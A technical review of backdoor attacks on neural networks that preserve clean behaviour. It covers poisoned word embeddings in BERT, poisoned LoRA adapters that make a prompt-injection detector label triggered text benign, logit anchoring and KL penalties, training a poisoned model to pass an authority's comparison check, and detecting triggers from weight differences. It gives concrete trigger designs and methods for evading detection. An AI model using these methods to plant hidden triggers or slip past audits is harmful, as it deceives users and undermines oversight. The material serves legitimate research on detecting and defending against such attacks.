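A text model can be backdoored without changing its clean behaviour at all. A language model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and looks up only the vectors for those in the input. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed the vector of a single rare letter string, such as "cf", and left every other weight alone. If a text doesn't contain the string, the model never uses the altered vector, so all its logits are the same as before.

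If no clean example contains the trigger word, the word's vector can take any value without affecting the clean loss, so the clean loss has exactly zero curvature in the directions that change only that vector.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the language model BERT, using five datasets of reviews and sentence pairs. When they had access to each task's own data, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on all five. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.03 points, compared with 0.6 to 5.0 points when they fine-tuned all the weights. The remaining losses presumably come from test texts that happen to contain the trigger string.

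The method also worked with several triggers at once. Yang and colleagues gave a five-class sentiment classifier one trigger word for each class, and its clean accuracy stayed at 54.59%. Attack success was still above 98% after they fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data. Clean data rarely contain the trigger word, so this training probably left the word's vector almost unchanged.

One vector has limited influence on a long text, though. Attack success dropped to 73% when a vector trained on sentences averaging 10 words was tested on product reviews averaging 78. The guarantee also depends on the model using the vector only to process its input. Many language models use the same table of vectors to score possible next words, so changing a word's vector also changes how likely those models are to produce that word.

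### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, restricts the weight perturbation differently. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. The product can change every entry, but only in a limited number of independent directions, called its rank. For a matrix with 1,536 rows and columns, a rank-16 update has about 49,000 adjustable numbers instead of 2.4 million. People often share these updates, called adapters, without the model they modify.

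Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a language model's instructions. The trigger was a short citation of a technical standard, and the target label was "benign". With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, attack success was 100% at ranks 16 and 32 but only 53% at rank 8. Clean accuracy was between 95.4% and 96.6% at every rank, so the backdoor needed a higher rank to work reliably than the ordinary task did.

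### Are small changes hard to notice?

Garg and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that a small perturbation could be mistaken for rounding error, since storing weights at lower precision also changes them slightly. However, there is no reason to expect rounding errors to favour a particular word, whereas a backdoor depends on one. Anyone with the original weights could also round them in the same way before comparing them with the suspect weights.

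Zhang and colleagues found some support for the broader idea that such backdoors are harder to detect. They used two detection methods, one based on a classifier's response to noise and the other on its response to specially altered images. Both detected the backdoored network trained from random weights more easily than the ones fine-tuned from the clean model. But neither method compares a network's weights with the original's.

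Anyone who can compare the model's embeddings with the original's would immediately find a single-embedding backdoor, because only one vector differs. Khilar describes an earlier defence that works even when fine-tuning has changed many vectors. It scores each word by how far its vector moved, adjusted for the word's frequency. A trigger word scored 0.44, while ordinary words scored below 0.1.

Khilar's own experiments removed this clue by keeping all the embeddings fixed, so that the backdoor had to be in the other layers. The method takes the difference $\Delta W$ between a suspect matrix and the same matrix in a trusted model. For every token (a word or word fragment) $k$ in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly this difference acts on the token:

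$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x(k) \rVert$$

Here $x(k)$ is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that layer, as measured in the original model. Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ alone is almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among clean fine-tunes:

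$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the six trigger phrases used in the main test. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, from two model families, the highest-scoring candidate was part of the trigger. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". In one of the two families, an ordinary clean fine-tune changed the examined matrices by about 0.1% of their length, far less than the changes in the CIFAR-10 table. Someone who has the original model and several clean fine-tunes for comparison can still find the trigger from a change this small.

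The method finds a trace of the backdoor, but not necessarily the weights that make it work. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, attack success was still 97%. Lelle found a similar mismatch in the adapters. Poisoning increased the updates most in one group of matrices, but replacing another group's outputs with those of a clean adapter did more to disable the backdoor. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

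Simpler measures of the weights are less reliable. Lelle measured how unevenly each adapter's changes were spread across the model's matrices. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones. This was the best of 19 measures tried on the same adapters, so some of its success may be luck. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the poisoned adapter scored higher in only about 65% of pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter, when guessing would give 50%. The adapters' random starting values affected the score more than the poison did.

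Khilar notes that the TrojAI programme also found weight analysis less effective on large, complex models. Khilar's method examines individual tokens instead of the overall size of the change, which might help it on larger models, but the main tests included no model above half a billion parameters.

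## Holding the outputs to those of the original model

Zhang and colleagues proposed logit anchoring, which penalises changes in the logits on clean inputs instead of limiting changes to the weights. They presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022.

### The anchoring loss

Anchoring uses two models, a frozen copy of the original and the one being fine-tuned. Both process the same clean input $x$. The anchoring loss is the logit distance between them, the measure used earlier to compare finished models:

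$$L_{\text{anchor}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \epsilon_i^2, \qquad \epsilon_i = s_i^* - s_i$$

Zhang and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary training loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\, L(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, L_{\text{anchor}}(D_{\text{clean}})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the training loss and the anchoring loss. At $\lambda = 2$, the anchoring loss has two thirds of the weight, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ it has less than 5%. The anchoring loss leaves out the poisoned examples, because their logits have to change for the backdoor to work. It also uses no labels, so anyone with the original model can calculate it on data unrelated to the task.

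Training on clean examples discourages wrong answers, but it doesn't keep the logits at their original values. Cross-entropy falls whenever the labelled class's logit rises relative to the others, even if the model was already right, so ordinary fine-tuning can keep changing the logits on inputs that the original model classified correctly.

### From logits to probabilities

A classifier's users see probabilities, or just the most likely class. Zhang and colleagues prove that small logit changes limit the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities:

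$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) \le \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1)\right) \sum_i \epsilon_i^2$$

The $o(1)$ term vanishes as the logit changes shrink. The proof starts from the effect of small logit changes on the probabilities, which is $p_i^* - p_i \approx p_i(\epsilon_i - \bar{\epsilon})$. Here $\bar{\epsilon} = \sum_j p_j \epsilon_j$ is the average logit change, weighted by the original probabilities. Substituting this into the KL formula and keeping the second-order terms gives

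$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i (\epsilon_i - \bar{\epsilon})^2$$

This is half the variance of the logit changes. The variance is at most their mean square, $\sum_i p_i \epsilon_i^2$, which is at most $\sum_i \epsilon_i^2$ because no probability is greater than 1.

Suppose the original probabilities are $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the logits change by $(0.1, -0.1, 0)$. The weighted average change is 0.05. The new probabilities are about 0.734, 0.172 and 0.095, and the KL divergence is about 0.0031. The squared logit changes sum to 0.02, so the bound is 0.01, about three times the actual KL divergence.

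This bound can be halved, although Zhang and colleagues call it tight. For logit changes of any size, the KL divergence equals half the variance of the changes under some set of probabilities between the old and the new. That variance is at most a quarter of the changes' squared range, and the squared range is at most twice the sum of their squares. The KL divergence is therefore at most $\frac{1}{4}\sum_i \epsilon_i^2$, or 0.005 in the example, and this version also holds for large changes.

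### The effect on clean loss

A second result concerns the average loss on clean data. It applies to a linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input's features, and it assumes that the original weights minimise the clean loss. For small changes, the clean loss then rises by

$$\Delta L \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j} p_i p_j (\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j)^2\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, \epsilon_i^2\right]$$

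where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the clean examples. The right-hand side is the anchoring loss with a weight of $p_i(1-p_i)$ on each class. This weight is 0.25 for a class with probability 0.5 but only about 0.01 for one with probability 0.99, so logit changes do most damage where the model is unsure.

The middle expression equals half the variance of the logit changes, which also approximates the KL divergence. The three-class example shows why the two agree. The change lowers the loss by 0.0469 if the first class is correct, raises it by 0.1531 if the second is correct, and raises it by 0.0531 if the third is correct. When the classes are correct as often as the original model predicts (70%, 20% and 10% of the time), the loss rises by 0.0031 on average, which is the KL divergence.

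A deep network's logits are not linear in its weights, so the result is only a guide to what happened in the experiments. Neither result shows how far training can reduce the anchoring loss, or whether the loss will stay small on inputs outside the fine-tuning data.

### Results on five datasets

Zhang and colleagues backdoored the image network ResNet-34 on three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They also backdoored BERT on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and the shorter SST-2. The original models had learned from the full training sets, but only 640 images or 64 sentences were available for fine-tuning. The trigger was a five-pixel pattern for images and the rare string "cf" for text.

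In this table, the first number in each pair is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for fine-tuning with anchoring. The last column is the correlation between the original and backdoored models' correctness on each input.

| Dataset | Original clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning | Attack success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.72% | 93.58% → 94.41% | 97.63% → 97.28% | 0.697 → 0.859 |
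| CIFAR-100 | 78.79% | 75.90% → 78.30% | 96.30% → 94.10% | 0.775 → 0.916 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.27% | 53.39% → 55.42% | 90.05% → 88.39% | 0.705 → 0.741 |
| IMDB | 93.59% | 78.91% → 84.85% | 99.96% → 99.88% | 0.350 → 0.470 |
| SST-2 | 92.32% | 87.61% → 88.53% | 99.77% → 99.66% | 0.676 → 0.707 |

On CIFAR-10, anchoring recovered 0.83 of the 1.14 percentage points of clean accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning lost. The gain was small but consistent. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 93.88% without anchoring and 94.48% with it, with standard deviations below 0.2. Anchoring had a larger effect on individual images. Judging by the correlations, ordinary fine-tuning changed whether the network was right on about 3.4% of test images, and anchoring cut this to about 1.5%. The best of the weight penalties, neural network surgery, reached a correlation of only 0.752.

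The distance between weights was again a poor predictor of the distance between outputs. Anchoring moved the weights by 1.331, further than the L2 penalty did, but its average logit distance was 0.356, compared with 1.158 for the L2 penalty. With the full training set, anchoring moved the weights slightly further than ordinary fine-tuning did (2.233 against 2.109), but its logit distance was 0.371, compared with 0.998 for fine-tuning.

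The reported logit distances are probably averages over the classes, although the formula sums over them. For ordinary fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report a logit distance of 0.678 and a KL divergence of 0.684. If 0.678 were the sum, the KL divergence could not exceed 0.17. The distances can therefore be compared within a dataset but not between datasets with different numbers of classes.

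### Where anchoring fell short

On IMDB, the anchored model's error rate was still more than double the original's, at 15.2% against 6.4%. The anchored model labelled about 11% of the reviews differently from the original, compared with about 18% after ordinary fine-tuning. A user who compared the two models on a few dozen reviews would probably notice the difference.

This may have been an unlucky run. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment five times with different poisoned examples, clean accuracy averaged 79.70% without anchoring and 89.38% with it. These averages suggest that anchoring recovers about 70% of the lost accuracy, rather than the 40% in the table, but still leaves a loss of about four points. On SST-2, the table overstates the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, which averaged 83.30% over five runs, compared with 87.20% with anchoring. With so little data, the results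 depend heavily on the choice of examples.

Some loss probably remains because anchoring fixes the logits only on the inputs it uses. BERT has over 100 million weights, and many settings of them would match the original model on 64 sentences but differ from it elsewhere. The Tiny-ImageNet result fits this explanation, since anchoring used 640 images, about three per class, and recovered only 2 of the 13 points lost. But on CIFAR-100, anchoring recovered most of the loss with only about six images per class, so the number of examples per class can't be the only factor.

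More data helped both methods. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.79% clean accuracy and anchoring reached 94.93%, both slightly above the original model. Anchoring's benefit there was closer agreement with the original model on individual images, with the correlation rising from 0.739 to 0.822.

### Matching another model, or more layers

Anchoring resembles knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Zhang and colleagues tested whether the teacher has to be the original model. They used the same squared-difference loss but took the target logits from other clean networks. They also tried anchoring the network's hidden layers as well as its logits. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 640 images:

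| What the fine-tuned network had to match | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Correlation | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.58% | 97.63% | 0.697 | 1.387 |
| Another network, 18 layers | 94.32% | 96.91% | 0.717 | 0.873 |
| Another network, 34 layers | 94.52% | 97.14% | 0.742 | 0.798 |
| Another network, 101 layers | 94.33% | 96.84% | 0.739 | 0.813 |
| Original's hidden layers and logits, all values averaged together | 93.75% | 97.79% | 0.702 | 1.365 |
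| Original's hidden layers and logits, averaged layer by layer | 94.17% | 97.48% | 0.773 | 0.605 |
| Original's logits | 94.41% | 97.28% | 0.859 | 0.356 |

The separately trained 34-layer teacher was the best choice by clean accuracy alone, but it makes different mistakes from the original model, and a student that imitates it will pick up some of them. The correlation of 0.742 shows that the backdoored model agreed with the original much less often than the anchored model did.

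The starting weights matter too. When Zhang and colleagues trained from random weights on the full dataset, with the original model as the teacher, the correlation was 0.674, compared with 0.822 when they used anchoring and started from the original weights.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty on every hidden layer interferes with learning. Another possible explanation is that these penalties put less weight on the logits. A network's early layers produce thousands of numbers for each image, so the ten logits barely affect an average over all the values. Averaging layer by layer gives the logits a seventh of the weight, and it gave better results.

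Distillation now more often uses KL divergence than squared differences. The standard loss, as described in *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025), divides both models' logits by a temperature $\tau$ before softmax and multiplies the KL divergence by $\tau^2$. At $\tau = 1$, classes with tiny probabilities hardly affect the loss. At high temperatures, the loss approaches half the variance of the logit changes across classes, with every class weighted equally. This is close to logit anchoring, except that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the loss.

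### What a larger λ costs

A very large $\lambda$ would leave the original model almost unchanged, with no backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ brought the outputs closer to the original model's but reduced attack success once $\lambda$ became too large. This is partly because the two weights in the total loss add up to one. At $\lambda = 100$, the training loss has less than 1% of the weight, so the network learns the trigger more slowly, and they trained it for a fixed number of steps.

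The penalty for learning a backdoor also depends on how much triggered and clean inputs have in common. Suppose a backdoor in a linear classifier works only if a bright corner pixel raises the target logit by 10. If that pixel is dark in every clean image, its weight never affects a clean logit, and the anchoring loss stays at zero however large $\lambda$ is. If the pixel is bright in 1% of clean images, the average anchoring loss is $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$, and a large $\lambda$ penalizes the backdoor heavily. Deep networks combine pixels through many shared weights, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

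For each image dataset, Zhang and colleagues tried 22 values of $\lambda$ between 0.00001 and 100 and recommended the one with the highest sum of clean accuracy and attack success. The chosen values ranged from 0.02 on SST-2 to 5 on CIFAR-100. Even within CIFAR-10, the best value was 2 with 640 images but 0.05 with the full training set, so a value that works in one setting may not work in another.

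This criterion gives a point of attack success the same weight as a point of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, anchoring raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered attack success by 2.2, which counts as a net gain of only 0.2. The criterion also doesn't measure agreement on individual inputs, so a larger $\lambda$ might have matched the original model more closely but made the backdoor less reliable.

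### A later test with logit distillation

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, tested a similar penalty on semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a whole category of images unrelated to the task. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier labels pictures of fruit and vegetables "horse". They imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training company, trains its own clean and poisoned models on the same task, and checks which group the company's model resembles.

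They also considered a company that knows about this check and trains its model to pass. In their experiments, the poisoned model started from a clean model's weights, and its loss on a clean example was

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{CE}} + (1 - \alpha)\left(1 - \frac{z \cdot z^*}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert z^* \rVert}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, and $z$ and $z^*$ are the two models' logit vectors. For backdoor examples, the loss had only the first term. The relative weights match those of logit anchoring with $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.1$ corresponds to $\lambda = 9$. But the cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so this penalty allows changes in confidence that logit anchoring would penalize.

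The trade-off was the same as before, with backdoors harder to activate at small values of $\alpha$, where the penalty was strongest. Berta and colleagues excluded models with attack success below 25% from much of their analysis.

Comparing logits could still distinguish many of the models from clean ones, depending on the inputs used. In a set of 28 models trained without the penalty, comparing logits on ordinary test images classified every model correctly. In a later set of 50 models, 15 of the 25 poisoned ones had been trained with the penalty, and the same comparison classified only 74% correctly. Using images generated from the suspect model raised this to 86%. Berta and colleagues designed these images to activate a class strongly while looking unlike its normal examples. For a model with the fruit backdoor, the images generated for the horse class looked like fruit.

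The two sets differed in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 74%. Still, the drop fits the IMDB result that a penalty on clean inputs makes the models agree on similar inputs but does little to constrain them elsewhere.

Small differences in outputs on clean inputs can also matter. Wang and Zhao added a backdoor to clean image classifiers by fine-tuning them with very small steps, which preserved their accuracy on clean inputs. Student models distilled from these classifiers also acquired the backdoor. Wang and Zhao suggest that the classifiers' outputs on clean inputs were slightly affected by the backdoor. If so, a model can keep its accuracy and still pass on a backdoor through those outputs.

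### KL penalties in language models

Some language-model backdoors preserve clean accuracy without any penalty on the outputs. Khilar reports attack success near 100% for small models whose clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. But accuracy on one task is weak evidence about the rest of a language model's behaviour, so researchers who want to preserve more of that behaviour often penalise the KL divergence from the original model.

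*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) uses a loss very similar to logit anchoring to create models with known hidden behaviours for research on interpreting weights. The loss is the cross-entropy on the target response for examples with the correct trigger, and the KL divergence from the original model for examples with an incorrect trigger or none. Examples with a correct or incorrect trigger have a weight of 1, and those with no trigger have a weight of 5. The clean examples need no labelled responses, because the original model's probabilities are the target. Including incorrect triggers should stop the backdoor from responding to phrases that merely resemble the real trigger. To check that the trigger causes the behaviour, *How to train your model organism* (2026) also measures how often the behaviour occurs on matching prompts with the trigger removed.

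A KL penalty applied to the wrong examples can also prevent a model from learning the new behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, studied models that learn one kind of harmful answer, such as insecure code or bad legal advice, and then give harmful answers on other subjects. They wanted to stop this spread without preventing the narrow behaviour. Unlike logit anchoring, their penalty applied to the examples that taught the new behaviour.

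A 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 18.8% of general questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with the KL penalty, averaged over four datasets. But the penalty also lowered the rate on the subject the model was trained on, from 35.7% to 19.2%. Mixing in 5% of ordinary questions and answers instead of using the penalty cut the general rate to 2.2% and left the rate on the training subject at 35.5%. A squared-distance penalty on hidden layers had almost no effect on either rate. These are single runs, but the pattern was similar on all four datasets.

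A formula from *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, helps explain how a KL penalty can block new behaviour. Suppose training rewards a behaviour with 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not, and subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. If the original model shows the behaviour with probability $q$, the best achievable probability $p$ satisfies

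$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds can grow about 22,000-fold. This can raise a probability of one in a thousand to 96%, but one in a million to only about 2%. A backdoor whose target behaviour is very unlikely under the original model would therefore be hard to learn if the penalty covered triggered inputs.

Kaczér and colleagues used cross-entropy instead of a reward, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but they saw a similar effect. They trained a model on algebra problems in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of these problems, depending on the version. With the KL penalty, it solved no more than it had before training. But the penalty did not lower the score on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.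 The Faroese answers are passages copied from a supplied text, so the original model may already have given them a reasonable probability.

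## Keeping clean accuracy without the original training data

Logit anchoring uses no labels, so the inputs don't have to come from the model's own task. This matters because developers often release a model without its training data, especially when those data are medical records or financial transactions. Lv and colleagues assume that the attacker has the original model but no data from its task, so they fine-tune the model on substitute data, such as photographs of celebrities for a model that recognises objects.

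An older method, the Trojaning Attack, reconstructs training images from the model. This step works only for classifiers, and Lv and colleagues report that it takes 5,000 minutes for a face-recognition model.

### A loss without correct answers

The loss has two terms. With $f(x)$ and $f^*(x)$ again standing for the logits of the original and backdoored models, it is

$$L_{\text{total}} = \sum_{x \in D_{\text{sub}}} d\big(f^*(x), f(x)\big) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{x \in D_{\text{trig}}} L\big(f^*(T(x)), t\big)$$

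The first sum covers clean substitute inputs and penalises any difference $d$ between the two models' logits. The paper does not specify how $d$ is computed. The second sum covers substitute inputs with the trigger added, and $L$ is the cross-entropy for the target label. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the backdoor term, whereas in logit anchoring it multiplied the penalty, so a larger value now gives the backdoor more weight.

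Zhang and colleagues also trained on the correct labels of clean examples, but the portraits have no such labels. On clean portraits, the new model is trained only to reproduce the original model's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The first term is essential. When Lv and colleagues instead used the *BadNets* approach on the same portraits, the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers fell to 0.1%, which is chance level, though the trigger still worked at least 99.95% of the time. They argue that the second term can use unrelated images because the network treats whatever surrounds the trigger as noise.

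### Adjusting the balance during training

Lv and colleagues found that a fixed $\lambda$ gave poor results. If it is too large, the model learns the backdoor but loses accuracy on its original task, and if it is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. The best value probably also changes during training. At the start, the two models are identical, so the first term is zero and only the backdoor term changes the weights. Once the model has learned the trigger, there is more to gain from repairing its other outputs.

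They therefore measure two scores on held-out substitute data after each round of training. $S$ is the average cosine similarity between the two models' logits on clean inputs, and $A$ is the attack success rate on triggered ones. The new weight is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha (S - A)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. At first $S$ is 1 and $A$ is close to zero, so the weight on the backdoor rises. If $A$ overtakes $S$, the weight falls. Training stops when both scores exceed chosen thresholds.

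| Task | Accuracy lost with fixed $\lambda$ | Attack success with fixed $\lambda$ | Accuracy lost with adjusted $\lambda$ | Attack success with adjusted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.70 points | 99.16% | 1.01 points | 99.71% |
| Face recognition | 14.03 points | 93.40% | 1.86 points | 100.00% |
| Traffic signs | 10.67 points | 98.26% | 1.98 points | 94.46% |

These large differences don't show that every fixed weight would fail. Lv and colleagues mention 1 as a typical fixed value and report no search over others, whereas Zhang and colleagues found fixed values that worked well on original data. The adjustment is also slow, since scores of 0.97 and 1 would change $\lambda$ by only 0.0015 per round with the paper's step size of 0.05. Some of the benefit may come from stopping at the right moment, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of the changing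 weight.

Lv and colleagues also discard substitute examples that resemble others in both content and logits, which cut the average training time on three large models from about 78 hours to 1.4 hours.

### Results on nine models

Lv and colleagues tested the method on seven classifiers, a network that reconstructs images of clothing, and a network that captions photographs. The last two columns show the cosine similarity between the original and backdoored models' outputs, first on substitute data and then on data from the original task.

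| Task | Substitute data | Clean performance | Attack success | Similarity, substitute | Similarity, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer (ViT) | Celebrity faces | 80.56% → 80.22% | 100.00% | 0.9891 | 0.9857 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | Celebrity faces | 70.52% → 70.16% | 99.31% | 0.9994 | 0.9976 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | 98.08% → 96.10% | 94.46% | 0.9934 | 0.9981 |
| Face recognition | Other faces | 79.08% → 77.22% | 100.00% | 0.9861 | 0.9893 |
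| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, overlap removed | 90.38% → 89.37% | 99.71% | 0.9999 | 0.9746 |
| IMDB film reviews, GPT-2 | News sentences | 83.55% → 81.70% | 100.00% | 0.9842 | 0.9769 |
| Income from census records | Forest records | 80.62% → 80.65% | 98.19% | 0.9645 | 0.9381 |
| Clothing reconstruction | Handwritten digits | 0.9620 → 0.9284 | 0.9418 | 0.9438 | 0.9501 |
| Photo captions | Other captioned photos | 0.2409 → 0.2365 | 0.7771 | 0.9680 | 0.9316 |

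The last two rows use scores on which 1 is a perfect match. Clean performance is scored against a reference image or caption, and attack success against the attacker's chosen output. The captioning backdoor was the least reliable, and its captions for triggered photographs often differed somewhat from the target sentence, "a woman is holding a cat in her kitchen".

No classifier lost more than two percentage points of clean accuracy, but the traffic-sign classifier's loss of 1.98 points roughly doubled its error rate, from 1.9% to 3.9%. The attack success rates also include inputs that already belonged to the target class, which matters when there are only two classes. For example, the original film-review model had an attack success rate of 50.73% without any backdoor.

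The vision transformer's loss of 0.34 points is the smallest of several the paper reports for that model. The same model loses 0.82 points with celebrity faces in one test and 1.97 in another, and one table lists the 0.34 under composite images made from four faces each.

On CIFAR-10, *BadNets* training with the original images reached 89.81% clean accuracy, only slightly higher than the substitute method's 89.37%. The difference in attack success was larger for small triggers. When the trigger covered 1.6% of the image instead of 6.3%, attack success was 95% with the original data and 52% with substitute data, though both methods kept clean accuracy at about 88.4%.

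Lv and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result by fine-tuning only the last group of layers, which lowered clean accuracy by 1.01 points. Fine-tuning nearly the whole network lowered it by 1.89 points and reduced attack success to 94%. Adding a second backdoor with its own trigger and target label reduced clean accuracy to 87.00%, and with three backdoors, attack success averaged 56%.

### Why matching unrelated outputs can help

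Lv and colleagues explain the first term informally. They argue that learning the trigger makes the model forget features of the images around it, which shifts the boundaries between classes, and that matching the original logits shifts them back. This argument doesn't explain why boundaries restored for portraits should also be right for photographs of dogs.

Suppose a linear model computes a logit as a weighted sum of two features, and fine-tuning changes the weights by $\delta$. The logit on input $x$ then changes by $\delta \cdot x$. If the substitute inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, a change of $\delta = (0, 5)$ does not change their logits, so the first loss term is zero. But the logit on an original input of $(1, 1)$ increases by 5.

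If $(2, 1)$ is added to the substitute data, the original input is the difference between two substitute inputs, $(2, 1) - (1, 0)$, so the change in its logit is the difference between the changes in theirs. If neither of their logits changes by more than 0.1, the original input's logit can't change by more than 0.2. Substitute data therefore limit the change in an original input's logit if some combination of them reproduces its features, even if no single substitute input looks like it.

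For a deep network, the same argument holds approximately when the weight change $\delta$ is small. The features are replaced by $J(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of the logits on $x$ with respect to every weight, and the logits change by about $J(x)\delta$. The logits on portraits and on photographs of dogs may depend on many of the same weights, particularly in early layers that detect edges and textures, so keeping the logits steady on one kind of image should limit how much they change on the other.

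Research on a related effect, subliminal learning, supports this idea. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with a digit classifier that has extra outputs, which its training ignores. A second network starts from the same initial weights and learns to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. It never sees a digit or a label, yet it classifies digits much better than chance. Both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so matching one set also changes the other.

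They calculate how a single training step on one input affects the outputs on another. For the matching term in a backdoor loss, with squared differences and step size $\eta$, the equivalent result for a substitute input $u$ and an original input $o$ is

$$\text{change in the logits on } o \;\approx\; -\eta\, J(o)\, J(u)^T J(u)\, \delta$$

up to a constant factor. If the product $J(o)J(u)^T$ is zero, the two inputs have no overlap and the step does nothing for the original task.

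Even with overlap, the step can harm the task. In the linear example, let $\delta = (1, -1)$, which leaves the logit on the original input $(1, 1)$ unchanged. Restoring the logit on the substitute input $(1, 0)$ can turn $\delta$ into $(0, -1)$. The weights are now closer to the original ones, but the logit on the original input is wrong by 1. Li and colleagues prove that the step cannot harm the task in this way if the difference between the two models came from a single training step on the same task input. Their guarantee doesn't apply to a backdoored model, because the difference comes from triggered substitute inputs.

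Such results are also local. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original theorem on subliminal learning covers the first training step near shared initial weights, and does not guarantee that the effect continues through a whole training run. Backdoor fine-tuning does meet the starting condition, because both models begin at the same weights. Shared initial weights may not be necessary, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found subliminal learning between language models that did not share them.

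In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) tested how much can be learned about a classifier from its outputs on unrelated images. They trained randomly initialized networks to match a teacher's outputs on various sets of images, then measured their accuracy on the teacher's own task. One teacher had 95.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and another had 65.66% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

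| Images used for matching | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training images | 95.98% | 67.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.56% | 20.69% |
| Computer-generated patterns | 94.02% | 56.89% |
| Food | 93.24% | 40.08% |
| Satellite images | 89.08% | 35.08% |
| Random noise | 69.24% | 5.37% |
| Pets | 30.85% | 15.67% |
| Aircraft | 11.39% | 11.31% |

Abstract patterns worked almost as well as real photographs for CIFAR-10, while aircraft images did barely better than guessing. CIFAR-10 has an airplane class, so the teacher's outputs were probably similar for most aircraft images and carried little information about the other nine classes. The amount of data also matters, since the pets set had only about 3,600 images, compared with 50,000 for the patterns and noise. With 200 classes, every substitute did at least six points worse than the original data.

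Training a new network on a teacher's outputs is a harder test than backdoor fine-tuning, because the new network has to learn the whole task. Backdoor fine-tuning starts with a model that can already do the task and only has to preserve that ability. That may be why portraits were enough for Lv and colleagues to preserve accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### Can similarity on substitute data replace a test on the original task?

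An attacker without the original data can't measure clean accuracy. Lv and colleagues suggest using logit similarity on the substitute data instead, because in their experiments it was close to the similarity on the original data. For six of the nine models, the two similarities differed by less than 0.01.

In the other three cases, the substitute data made the models look more alike than they were. For CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.9999 on substitute images and 0.9746 on original ones, which correspond to angles of about 1 and 13 degrees between logit vectors. For captioning, the similarities were 0.9680 and 0.9316, or about 15 and 21 degrees. The gap was much larger for TrojanNet, the attached network that misfired on faces.

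Similarity on substitute data can also be higher for the wrong model. On CIFAR-10, a model with a different trigger pattern of the same size had lower similarity on the substitute data (0.9742) but higher similarity on the original data (0.9821).

Neither similarity predicts accuracy well. The traffic-sign model had the highest similarity on original data, 0.9981, and the largest loss of accuracy among the classifiers. The census model had the lowest similarity of the classifiers, 0.9381, and lost no accuracy. This is possible because logit changes reduce accuracy most where the model is unsure.

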